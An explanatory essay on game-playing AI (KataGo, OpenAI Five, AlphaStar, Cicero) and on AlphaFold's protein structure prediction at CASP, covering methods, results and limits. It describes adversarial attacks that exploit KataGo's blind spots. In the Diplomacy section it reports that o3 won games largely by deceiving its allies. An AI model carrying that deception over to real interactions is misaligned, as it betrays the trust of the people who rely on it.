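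Humans can beat top Go programs, however, by exploiting their weaknesses instead of trying to play good Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to find KataGo's weaknesses. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by causing it to make serious blunders. The same strategy worked against other top programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

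In the best-known version, the attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures it. Strong human players easily see the danger. KataGo probably misses it because self-play mostly produces positions that arise between two good players, so it had little practice with such odd ones. AlphaGo Zero's training had already shown that a very strong program can still have gaps in the basics. It mastered ladders, a simple capturing pattern that beginners learn early, only late in training.

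Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted even after KataGo had trained against the attack. The contest could still be called unfair, because the attacking program practised extensively against a version of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. An opponent who could replay the same games endlessly might find exploitable habits in a human champion too, though a champion who lost to this trick would probably not keep falling for it.

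In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried stronger defences. They trained KataGo on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, put it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and tested a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not test whether it had the same weakness. It probably did, because the attack worked against several similar programs. If so, AlphaGo was better than any human at the games strong players normally play, but it could not reliably handle every position the rules allow.

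## What did the Dota, StarCraft and Diplomacy projects leave behind?

Go players see the whole board and take turns. After AlphaGo, teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta each took on a game that lacks one or both of these features. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are real-time video games played on a mostly hidden map. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. The three systems beat strong human players, under very different restrictions, and none was later used for anything besides playing its game.

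### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other team's base, and each player controls one hero with its own abilities. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, chose an action for each hero 7.5 times a second. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this came to about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game, each from at least 8,000 possible actions.

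A neural network with 159 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, made these decisions, with a separate copy for each hero. It learned without any human games by playing against its latest version 80% of the time and older versions the rest. One win or loss every 45 minutes is very little to learn from, so OpenAI added smaller rewards for events such as collecting resources. Team members who knew Dota chose these rewards, so training still used some human knowledge.

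The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. Like AlphaGo's self-play training, it makes successful actions more likely, but it limits how far each round of training can go. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage, meaning how much better things went than the network had forecast. PPO adjusts the network to maximise the average of

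min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" keeps r between the two limits. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and that an action with a probability of 10% worked out well. The formula gives no further credit for raising that probability above 12% until the system has played new games. A few lucky games therefore can't pull the network far off course.

OpenAI also had to decide how much weight to give distant rewards. Each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ, slightly below 1. Since a step lasts 0.133 seconds, the training has a horizon of

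H = 0.133 / (1 − γ) seconds

and a reward that far away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Berner and colleagues took a skilled version that had trained with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer ones. It won more games as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried, between six and twelve minutes. The training could evidently connect an action with consequences many minutes later, which was one of the main things researchers had doubted it could do.

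OpenAI Five played a narrower game than professionals do. People choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17, and OpenAI banned items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. The network also received everything its team could see as data, all at once, while a person has to click around the map. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person.

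In August 2018 OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against a team of mostly former professionals. According to OpenAI, the system lost the third game after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that later that month it lost two games to top players at Dota's world championship. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

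OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in which opponents quit. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it, for a total of 42 wins. Four days of play by people is a much weaker test than the automated attacks on KataGo, so a reliable trick against OpenAI Five may well have existed.

### What the win over OG cost

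During the ten months of training, Valve, the game's publisher, released new versions of Dota and the team kept adding features, so something changed about every two weeks. Restarting training each time was impractical, so OpenAI developed tools for altering a trained network without losing its skill, which it calls surgery. After a simple change, the altered network had to give every action the same probability as before. When engineers add an input, for example, they can set its connections to zero so that it has no effect until training adjusts them. OpenAI performed surgery more than twenty times, and moved to a new version of Dota just eight days before the match with OG.

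The training run took about 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. After the match, OpenAI trained a second network, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and code. Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

A team that already knew exactly what to build could therefore have beaten the champions with about a fifth of the computation. The rest went into finding out what worked and keeping up with a changing game. Surgery saved time, but the repeatedly altered network levelled off at a weaker standard than the one trained from scratch. The 770 figure covers only the main run and leaves out earlier experiments and the salaries of a large team.

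### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is usually played between two players, who each pick one of three races, build up an economy and an army, and scout for an enemy who is mostly out of sight. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that this training alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players.

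DeepMind had been able to remove human games from AlphaGo's training without weakening it, but AlphaStar relied on them. In a smaller experiment, AlphaStar reached an Elo rating of 1,540 with human data and 149 without, below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent. Vinyals and colleagues use aircraft to illustrate the problem. A system that has learned to fight on the ground will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it uses them badly. It would need to stumble on thousands of correct steps in a row before the new strategy worked better, so trial and error leads it back to fighting on the ground.

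StarCraft strategies also tend to beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. A system that practises only against its latest self may therefore cycle through the same strategies without getting better overall. In DeepMind's tests, plain self-play produced a player that had a high rating but was prone to forgetting what it had learned. Its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept older opponents in training.

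DeepMind's solution was a league in which the main agents played against themselves and against saved players from throughout training, meeting the most difficult ones most often. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, the league gives that opponent a weight of (1 − x)^p. With p set to 2, an agent that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time will play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

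The league also contained "exploiters", which trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter could specialise in one trick without being a good all-round player, and the main agents then had to learn to counter that trick.

AlphaStar's final league trained twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPUs, or about 17,000 TPU-days in total. This figure can't be converted directly into petaflop/s-days because the conversion depends on how fully the chips were used. Berner and colleagues count AlphaStar among the projects that matched or slightly exceeded the scale of OpenAI Five.

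### The argument over AlphaStar's speed

The public first heard of AlphaStar in January 2019, before that final league existed. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that an earlier version had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in private matches in December 2018. All ten games were played on one map between Protoss armies, although TLO specialised in another race. The players faced a different AlphaStar agent in each game, so they had little chance to learn one opponent's habits.

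In those games AlphaStar received data on every visible unit without having to move a camera around the map. DeepMind also trained a version that did have to move a camera. That version scored almost as well against other AlphaStar agents but lost a live exhibition game to MaNa. It had trained for only seven days, so the camera may not have been the reason it lost. When the StarCraft site TL.net ran the headline *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a reader objected that the real record was 10–0 without the camera and 0–1 with it.

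The bigger dispute was about speed. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with MaNa's 390, and attributed the wins to better decisions. Critics answered that the average hid short bursts of clicking at superhuman speed. The forum post *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises an essay in which Aleksi Pietikäinen put these bursts at over 1,000 actions a minute for five seconds.

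In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) reviewed the recordings and got lower numbers that still support the critics. In one game, MaNa's fastest five seconds came near the start, when he was flicking between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in the battle that probably decided the game. Korzekwa found no professional who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 useful actions a minute in combat, whereas AlphaStar's peak was at least close to 500 in every win over MaNa, with perfect accuracy. He thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed but admits this is hard to prove.

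DeepMind changed the conditions for a second test in 2019. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It played all three races, with a separate agent for each, under anonymous accounts on the game's official online ladder. Its ratings placed it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe.

This is much better evidence than the January matches, though for a more modest claim. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of 90,000 players, but up to about 180 were still better, so it did not reach the superhuman level that AlphaGo had reached in Go. The final ratings are based on 30 games for each race. Opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and rarely played it more than once, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure whether players could learn to exploit it through repeated play.

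Tightening AlphaStar's action limit made it weaker, but surprisingly, so did loosening it. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent allowed more actions may focus its practice on fine control of its units and explore fewer strategies.

### Cicero

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that nobody can beat on average. There is no such guarantee in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory in Europe before the First World War and an attack often needs support from another player's army. A program that has only played itself may develop habits that human allies find unreasonable. Meta's researchers had already built a self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly when playing with several people.

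Their next system was Cicero, published in 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how it combined a planning module with a language model. The planning module predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversations so far, then chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to. The language model wrote a message that fitted those moves, and filters threw out messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave away too much. Cicero repeated these steps whenever it sent or received a message.

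To keep its predictions realistic, the planning module balanced what would be good for a player against what people usually do. It gave each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

where τ(a) is how often people choose the action in that situation, Q(a) is its expected value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction sticks to human habits. Suppose that people choose a safe move 80% of the time and a bold one 20%, and that the moves are worth 0.2 and 0.5. With λ at 1, the module expects the bold move about 25% of the time. With λ at 0.1, it expects it about 83% of the time.

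Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters and learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 online games. Meta labelled these messages with the moves they seemed to be about, so that the model would learn to write messages that fit a given plan. Diplomacy experts rated 37% of Cicero's sample messages as high quality, compared with 21% for a version that was given neither the board nor the plan.

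Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with five minutes for each negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who had played at least five. The opponents had not been told they were playing an AI, and none of their messages during the games showed that they had guessed.

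### Was it the talking?

A program can score highly at Diplomacy without negotiating well. According to *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, an earlier program, SearchBot, ranked in the top 2% of players on the same website in games without messages.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the effects of Cicero's strategy and its conversation. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. These copies sent normal messages in some games, only messages about moves in others, and random messages from old games in the rest. Players win by capturing territories called supply centres. Changing the kind of message added at most an estimated 0.2 centres, too little to distinguish from zero, while playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8. But copies of one program can probably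 predict each other fairly well without talking, so this doesn't show that messages are useless with people.

The researchers then ran 24 games between Cicero and people, and Cicero won 20. It was clearly the stronger player, but the result is less one-sided than it sounds. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good.

But it was less persuasive. Players entered their intended moves before each round of negotiation, so the researchers could count how often someone dropped a plan and adopted another player's suggestion. These are the success rates:

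| Who made the suggestion | To a person | To Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Distrust may explain part of the gap. The players knew that some of their opponents were bots and became good at spotting them. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. But Cicero seems to have broken its promises to people about half as often as other people did, although only about half of the broken promises that the researchers' software flagged were real.

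Most of Cicero's advantage therefore probably came from planning. It still had to talk well enough to be accepted as a player, which was an achievement for a language model in 2022. A more direct test of how much planning mattered would be to have a silent Cicero play against people who could talk to one another, but in its 24 games with people it could always send messages. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn. It could not plan to build a friendship that would help it later, which is much of what good human players do.

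### Players, methods and people

The trained systems themselves had the least influence. OpenAI Five could not use the other 100 heroes in Dota, let alone play StarCraft. OpenAI was surprised to find that it could play on mixed teams with people without being specially trained to, a small sign that its skills carried over within Dota. Meta released Cicero to other researchers, which made Wongkamjan and colleagues' study possible.

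The methods have a stronger claim to be the projects' legacy, though PPO, the algorithm people often cite as the link between Dota and chatbots, came before OpenAI Five. Its inventors had tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and the Dota team chose it because it was the first method they tried that showed any progress. OpenAI also used it in 2019 to train a language model on human preferences, in 2022 to make its InstructGPT models follow instructions, and later that year for ChatGPT.

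The Dota project added evidence that PPO kept working at a much larger scale. NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* quotes OpenAI's 2018 statement that long-term planning had emerged "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". OpenAI said this before ChatGPT existed, so the claim can't have been made up later to justify the project. OpenAI also used Rapid, the software platform behind OpenAI Five, to train a robot hand. None of this shows that OpenAI would have trained its chatbots differently without Dota.

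DeepMind hoped that AlphaStar's network design would help with weather forecasting and language, but a central part of that design, the transformer, came from research on machine translation. Like a chatbot, AlphaStar was trained first to imitate people and then through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. OpenAI's 2019 work on human preferences used the same kind of penalty and came out a month before the full AlphaStar paper, so the resemblance is not evidence that one led to the other.

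The projects' influence is easier to trace through the people who worked on them. Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the Dota paper, became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024, and the company credited him with leading work on OpenAI Five and GPT-4. Oriol Vinyals, who led AlphaStar, became a technical lead of Google's Gemini models. Alexander Wei went from Cicero to OpenAI, where he worked on its 2025 olympiad result.

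Noam Brown made the best-known move, leaving Meta for OpenAI in 2023. He said he wanted to make the methods he had used in poker and Diplomacy truly general, and he then worked on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Brown traces his interest in test-time compute mainly to his poker work, years before Cicero, when he found that letting a program compute for 20 seconds helped as much as making it vastly larger. Cicero planned by calculating the value of possible moves, whereas o1 reasons in writing. Brown therefore seems to have brought OpenAI his experience and his belief in test-time compute rather than any part of Cicero.

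### General-purpose models at the table

By 2025 general-purpose models could play many games without specific training, but not nearly as well as specialist systems. In August 2025 Kaggle held a chess tournament for eight language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Some of the others lost games because they kept attempting illegal moves. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, which is typical of a casual club player and far below modern chess programs.

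AI models needed more help with longer games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the children's game Pokémon Blue in May 2025 using a harness, software that tracked the map and read information from the game's memory. Its first complete run took over 800 hours. In 2026 the harness could still determine the outcome, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 played one of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The media company Every had language models play Diplomacy against one another in June 2025, and o3 did best, often by deceiving its allies. Cicero, by contrast, had to be largely honest because its messages followed its plans. Every's results can't be compared with Cicero's score, which came from games against people.

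Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the 2025 results don't show what current models can do. Dota and StarCraft would still be awkward for a model that reasons in writing, because OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second and a long chain of reasoning takes far longer than the time between actions. Diplomacy would be the easiest of the three games for testing a general-purpose model against the specialist, because it allows minutes for each turn and Cicero is available to researchers.

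## Why did AlphaFold's win at CASP carry so far?

DeepMind's AlphaFold is as specialised as its Go and StarCraft players, since it only predicts the shapes of molecules, chiefly proteins. But biologists had wanted such predictions for half a century, and CASP tested the very task they needed done.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Christian Anfinsen's experiments showed in 1961 that the order of the amino acids is usually enough to determine the shape. Biologists can read that order cheaply from genes, but working out the shape in a laboratory takes months or years. About 100,000 proteins had known structures, out of billions of known sequences, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

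A computer can't find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. A chain of 100 amino acids would need about 10⁵² years to find the right shape at random, yet most simple proteins fold within seconds (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*). Simulating the physics has worked only for chains of up to about 80 amino acids. AlphaFold predicts the final shape but does not show how the protein folds into it.

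### A blind test every two years

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they are about to solve or haven't yet published. The organisers release only the amino-acid sequences, and teams typically have three weeks to submit their models. Assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures without knowing who made them. According to CASP (2026), assessors can't compete in the part of the contest they judge, and teams that don't submit a summary of their methods get no recognition. The teams with the best models or the most interesting methods get to speak at a conference.

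The organisers also pick difficult proteins. Bouatta and colleagues say that a typical CASP target is harder than a randomly chosen new structure. A "template-based" target resembles a protein whose structure is already public, so a team can start from that structure and adjust it. A "free-modelling" target has no detectable relative among the known structures.

CASP's main score is the GDT_TS, or global distance test total score. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* (2021) defines it as

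GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the model places within 1 ångström (Å) of their true positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. Suppose that a protein has 100 amino acids and a model places 60 of them within 1 Å, 80 within 2 Å, 90 within 4 Å and 98 within 8 Å. Its score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82.

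A model that gets most of a protein right can score well even if one part is badly wrong. If it places 70 of 100 amino acids perfectly and the rest are 20 Å out, it scores 70, even though its root-mean-square error is about 11 Å. A model with every amino acid 3 Å out scores only 50. Bouatta and colleagues treat a score of 70 as roughly the right overall shape, 90 as correct down to atomic detail, and anything over 95 as within the accuracy of experiments.

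### The wins of 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, at CASP13. AlphaFold's median score was 68.5 over all targets and 58.9 in free modelling, compared with about 40 in free modelling for the best group two years earlier. CASP also ranks teams by summed z-scores, which measure how far a team stands above the average entrant on each target. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold 52.8 points in free modelling, against 36.6 for the runner-up. AlphaFold won clearly, but several other groups had also improved a lot by using neural networks.

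For CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind built a completely different system, AlphaFold 2. Its median score was 92.4 over all targets and 87 in free modelling. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives its summed score as 244.0, against 92.1 for the second-placed team, BAKER, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. The totals for the two years cover different sets of targets, so they can't be compared directly, but DeepMind's lead over second place had grown from 44% to 165%.

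AlphaFold 2's median error in tracing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best team. Those figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, which is probably why Bouatta and colleagues give AlphaFold 2 a higher median error of about 1.6 Å. AlphaFold 2 did poorly on five of about 100 targets, three of which were parts of larger complexes. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were among the assessors, wrote in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that many of its models were practically indistinguishable from the experimental structures.

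### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related sequences, mostly versions of the same protein in other species. It lines them up in a table with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. Two columns that change together are a clue to the protein's shape. For example, if position 10 has a positive charge and position 85 a negative one in some species, and both charges are reversed in others, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. The system can also look up known structures of related proteins.

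A second table, the **pair representation**, has a cell for every pair of positions and stores what the network has worked out about how they relate. The network fills it partly from the first table. In simplified form, the cell for positions i and j receives

Σₛ mₛᵢ ⊗ mₛⱼ

where mₛᵢ is the list of numbers that describes position i in sequence s, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Adding the results over all the sequences brings out columns that vary together.

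Both tables then pass through 48 attention blocks, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer. Attention, a mechanism from machine translation, calculates how relevant each item is to every other and passes information accordingly. In the pair table, AlphaFold organizes attention around triangles of positions. If position i is 5 Å from k, and k is 6 Å from j, then i and j can't be more than 11 Å apart, so the network updates the cell for i and j using the cells that link each of them to k. The first AlphaFold had no such step. Its predicted distances could contradict one another, and a separate physics-based program had to reconcile them.

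The **structure module** converts the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid triangle that can move and rotate independently, and starts with all of them at the same point. It then adjusts their positions step by step, letting the chain break so that it can correct one stretch without moving the rest. Its calculations give the same shape whichever way the protein faces.

In training, the system compares the predicted and true structures many times, lining them up on a different amino acid each time. It tries to reduce the average of

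min( dᵢₖ , c )

where dᵢₖ is the error in atom i when the structures line up on amino acid k, and c is a cap that stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating.

The network then feeds its output back in and repeats the process, which DeepMind calls recycling. In CASP14, each protein went through the 48 blocks four times. The network found the right shape for an easy target in the first few blocks, but for ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the parts almost until the end.

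Finally, AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence estimate from 0 to 100, which predicts how closely the structure around it will match experiment. On 10,795 proteins whose structures were published after the training data ended, the average accuracy was within about two points of the estimate (the correlation was 0.76). Biologists can therefore tell which parts of a prediction to rely on, which matters far more in a laboratory than in a contest.

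### Built for proteins more than for CASP

AlphaFold 2's attention mechanism came from language processing, and its recycling resembles methods from computer vision. Bouatta and colleagues note that no version DeepMind had described used reinforcement learning, the core of AlphaGo. This supports Dean's view that AlphaFold did not inherit AlphaGo's methods. The table of related sequences, the rigid triangles and the training formula were designed for proteins, so AlphaFold could not be used for Go or translation.

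Little of this was specific to CASP. The clearest exception was ensembling, in which DeepMind ran the main network several times on different selections of related sequences. After the contest, the team found that leaving it out barely reduced accuracy and made the system eight times as fast. Most users therefore run the system without it.

DeepMind did not win through sheer computing power. Training one AlphaFold 2 network took 128 TPU cores about 11 days, or about 1,400 core-days, and the final system used five such networks. Training the final league of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, took about 17,000 TPU-days. Neither figure includes earlier failed designs and trial runs.

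### What carried over within biology

DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 proteins that had become public after its training data ended and had no close match in that data. The median error was 1.46 Å, higher than the 0.96 Å at CASP, but this test scored whole chains, including how their parts fit together, while CASP scored compact sections separately. DeepMind ran the test itself, but later CASP rounds independently confirmed the result.

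By 2021, experimentally determined structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) ran AlphaFold on nearly all human proteins, and it made confident predictions for 58% of their amino acids. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute then built a free database, which has grown to more than 200 million predictions.

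These totals don't show how many of the predictions are useful. Better evidence comes from crystallography, where X-ray measurements lack some of the information needed to build a structure. A good guess at the protein's shape can supply it, but a wrong guess won't fit the measurements, so this is a demanding test. Terwilliger and colleagues took the X-ray data behind 215 recently published structures and tried to solve them again automatically, using AlphaFold for the initial guess (*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, 2023). In 87% of cases they got a model that placed at least half of the amino acids within 2 Å of the published structure.

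Predictions can expose mistakes in experiments. At CASP16 in 2024, the assessors used the submitted models to suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

AlphaFold 2 was trained to predict single protein chains, but its methods also helped predict how proteins join into complexes, which many need to do to work. DeepMind released a version for complexes in 2021, and predictions of how proteins fit together improved enormously at CASP15 in 2022. The organisers attribute the improvement to AlphaFold's methods, which outside teams had adopted by then. Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and academic partners have since added almost two million predicted complexes to the database, as reported in The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures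 at Scale*.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It replaces the structure module with a process that starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into a plausible arrangement, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. For proteins alone, the gain was small. Elofsson (2025) found in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on complexes, but that the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a great many candidate models for each target. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* reports that on 12 single proteins, the public AlphaFold 3 server averaged 83.0 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 82.5, though the server made only a handful of models per protein and AlphaFold 2 made hundreds or thousands. AlphaFold 3 therefore seems to need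 much less test-time compute for a similar result.

### Where AlphaFold falls short

Many proteins have more than one working shape. A channel in a cell membrane, for example, may open and close. AlphaFold has learned to predict the shape most likely to appear in published structures, most of which come from crystals. CASP16 included ten targets with several distinct shapes, and its assessors counted five as partial successes. Teams accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one target, and even in that case the public data contained distantly related proteins in a similar state.

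AlphaFold 2 also depends on related sequences. Its accuracy falls sharply when it has fewer than about 30 to compare, and improves little beyond about 100. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large databases of sequences, mostly from microbes in the environment, the average CASP14 score dropped by 6.1 points. The drop came mainly from a few proteins that lost more than 20 points, while most hardly changed. This weakness matters for antibodies because the site where an antibody binds its target has no shared evolutionary history to learn from. Even the most successful team at CASP16 did badly on three of the eight antibody targets.

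AlphaFold also has trouble predicting the effects of mutations. A change to a single amino acid can ruin a protein, but it barely alters the table of related sequences that AlphaFold works from. Buel and Walters (2022), in *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?*, found that AlphaFold 2 still predicted the normal shape for mutants that experiments had shown to be disrupted. At CASP15, however, several teams correctly predicted that one mutation would make two copies of a protein swap parts.

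The hardest questions are about drugs. AlphaFold 3 beat every team at CASP16 in predicting how small molecules sit in proteins, with a median error of just over 1 Å. Researchers in the field usually count errors under 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think chemists would want 1 Å, which only about half of the predictions achieved. The test was also fairly easy, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and similar complexes were already on record.

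Some of AlphaFold 3's predictions are physically impossible. Its developers reported that 4.4% of its predictions on a standard set of protein–drug complexes had part of a molecule in the wrong mirror-image form, even though the input specified the right one. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested the model's physics more directly in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein–ligand interactions*. They changed the amino acids around a binding site so that the molecule should no longer bind there. In some cases they filled the site with bulky amino acids. AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems often placed the molecule there anyway. The systems had apparently learned where such molecules usually bind, but had not fully learned the physics that holds them there.

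Knowing where a drug sits also isn't enough to predict how tightly it binds. The best CASP16 predictions of binding strength had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.42. If no two drugs tie, this means they ranked a random pair correctly 71% of the time ((1 + 0.42) / 2), compared with 50% for guessing. Teams did no better after the organisers gave them the experimental structures, so errors in predicted structures were not what held them back.

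This helps explain why structure prediction has sped up only part of the work of finding medicines. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, has raised at least $7.7 billion but hasn't yet tested a drug in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight* (2026). Drug development is slow, so the lack of human testing isn't a sign of failure, but the largest commercial hopes for AlphaFold remain unproven.

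### Public data and public release

Work on CASP was useful largely because CASP set real problems. Working laboratories supplied the proteins, and the score measured how far a prediction was from the structure they were trying to find. To do well across 100 unfamiliar proteins, a team almost had to get good at predicting protein structures. The last improvements in the Netflix Prize score, by contrast, no longer mattered to customers.

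DeepMind chose to publish AlphaFold 2's code and first predictions in July 2021, seven months after the CASP14 results. It was more restrictive with AlphaFold 3, which outsiders could at first use only through a website with daily limits. By the time DeepMind released that model's code for non-commercial use six months later, other groups were building their own versions. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* lists two families of such models, Boltz and Chai. They were much easier to build because DeepMind had already published details of its methods.

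AlphaFold also depended heavily on other people's work. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, points to the decades of experiments that determined protein structures. The results went into the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 175,000 entries by 2021. DeepMind's rivals could use the same archive, and some also used the database of 2.2 billion sequences that AlphaFold 2 searched, so the data can't explain why AlphaFold 2 did so much better.

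But without the data there would have been little to learn from, as results on RNA suggest. RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, also folds into shapes, but laboratories have solved far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. Only 116 were released in 2024. At CASP16 neural networks did no better on RNA than older methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of data is the most likely reason, though RNA also folds according to different rules from proteins.

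The number of protein structures may matter less than it seems. Ahdritz and colleagues (2024), who rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as an open system called OpenFold, found that a random sample of about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, was enough to train a model nearly as accurate. Those chains still covered a very wide range of shapes, which biologists had needed decades to collect. The model trained on them also had just as many related sequences to use as input.

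### CASP after AlphaFold

DeepMind did not enter CASP15 or CASP16, but its methods dominated both. In 2024, 110 research groups from 22 countries entered CASP16, and most of the successful ones used some version of AlphaFold. The best group on single proteins, Yang-Server, did slightly better than AlphaFold 3 by choosing related sequences more carefully. The official assessment, *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports that at least one team got the overall fold right for every target. Scores for single proteins barely rose between 2022 and 2024, probably because most predictions were already about as close to the experimental structures as experimental error allows. Progress on complexes had also slowed, although there was more room for improvement.

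The organisers therefore aimed CASP17, in 2026, at targets the methods still handled badly, including antibodies, drug molecules, RNA, proteins with several shapes and proteins with few known relatives. Having tuned a system to the single proteins of 2020 would help a developer little with these targets. According to CASP (2026), 269 groups registered, 74 of them automatic servers.

The first reported winner is a Chinese team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that the team came first in several categories, including single proteins, protein complexes and antibody complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best of their models. Mao and Yang don't name these programs, so it is unclear whether AlphaFold's descendants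 still lead. CASP also gave every team large batches of AlphaFold-based models partway through, so even a team with its own method could have drawn on AlphaFold.

Google has broken up the AlphaFold team, moving some members to work on its general-purpose Gemini models and others to Isomorphic Labs, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (2026). John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

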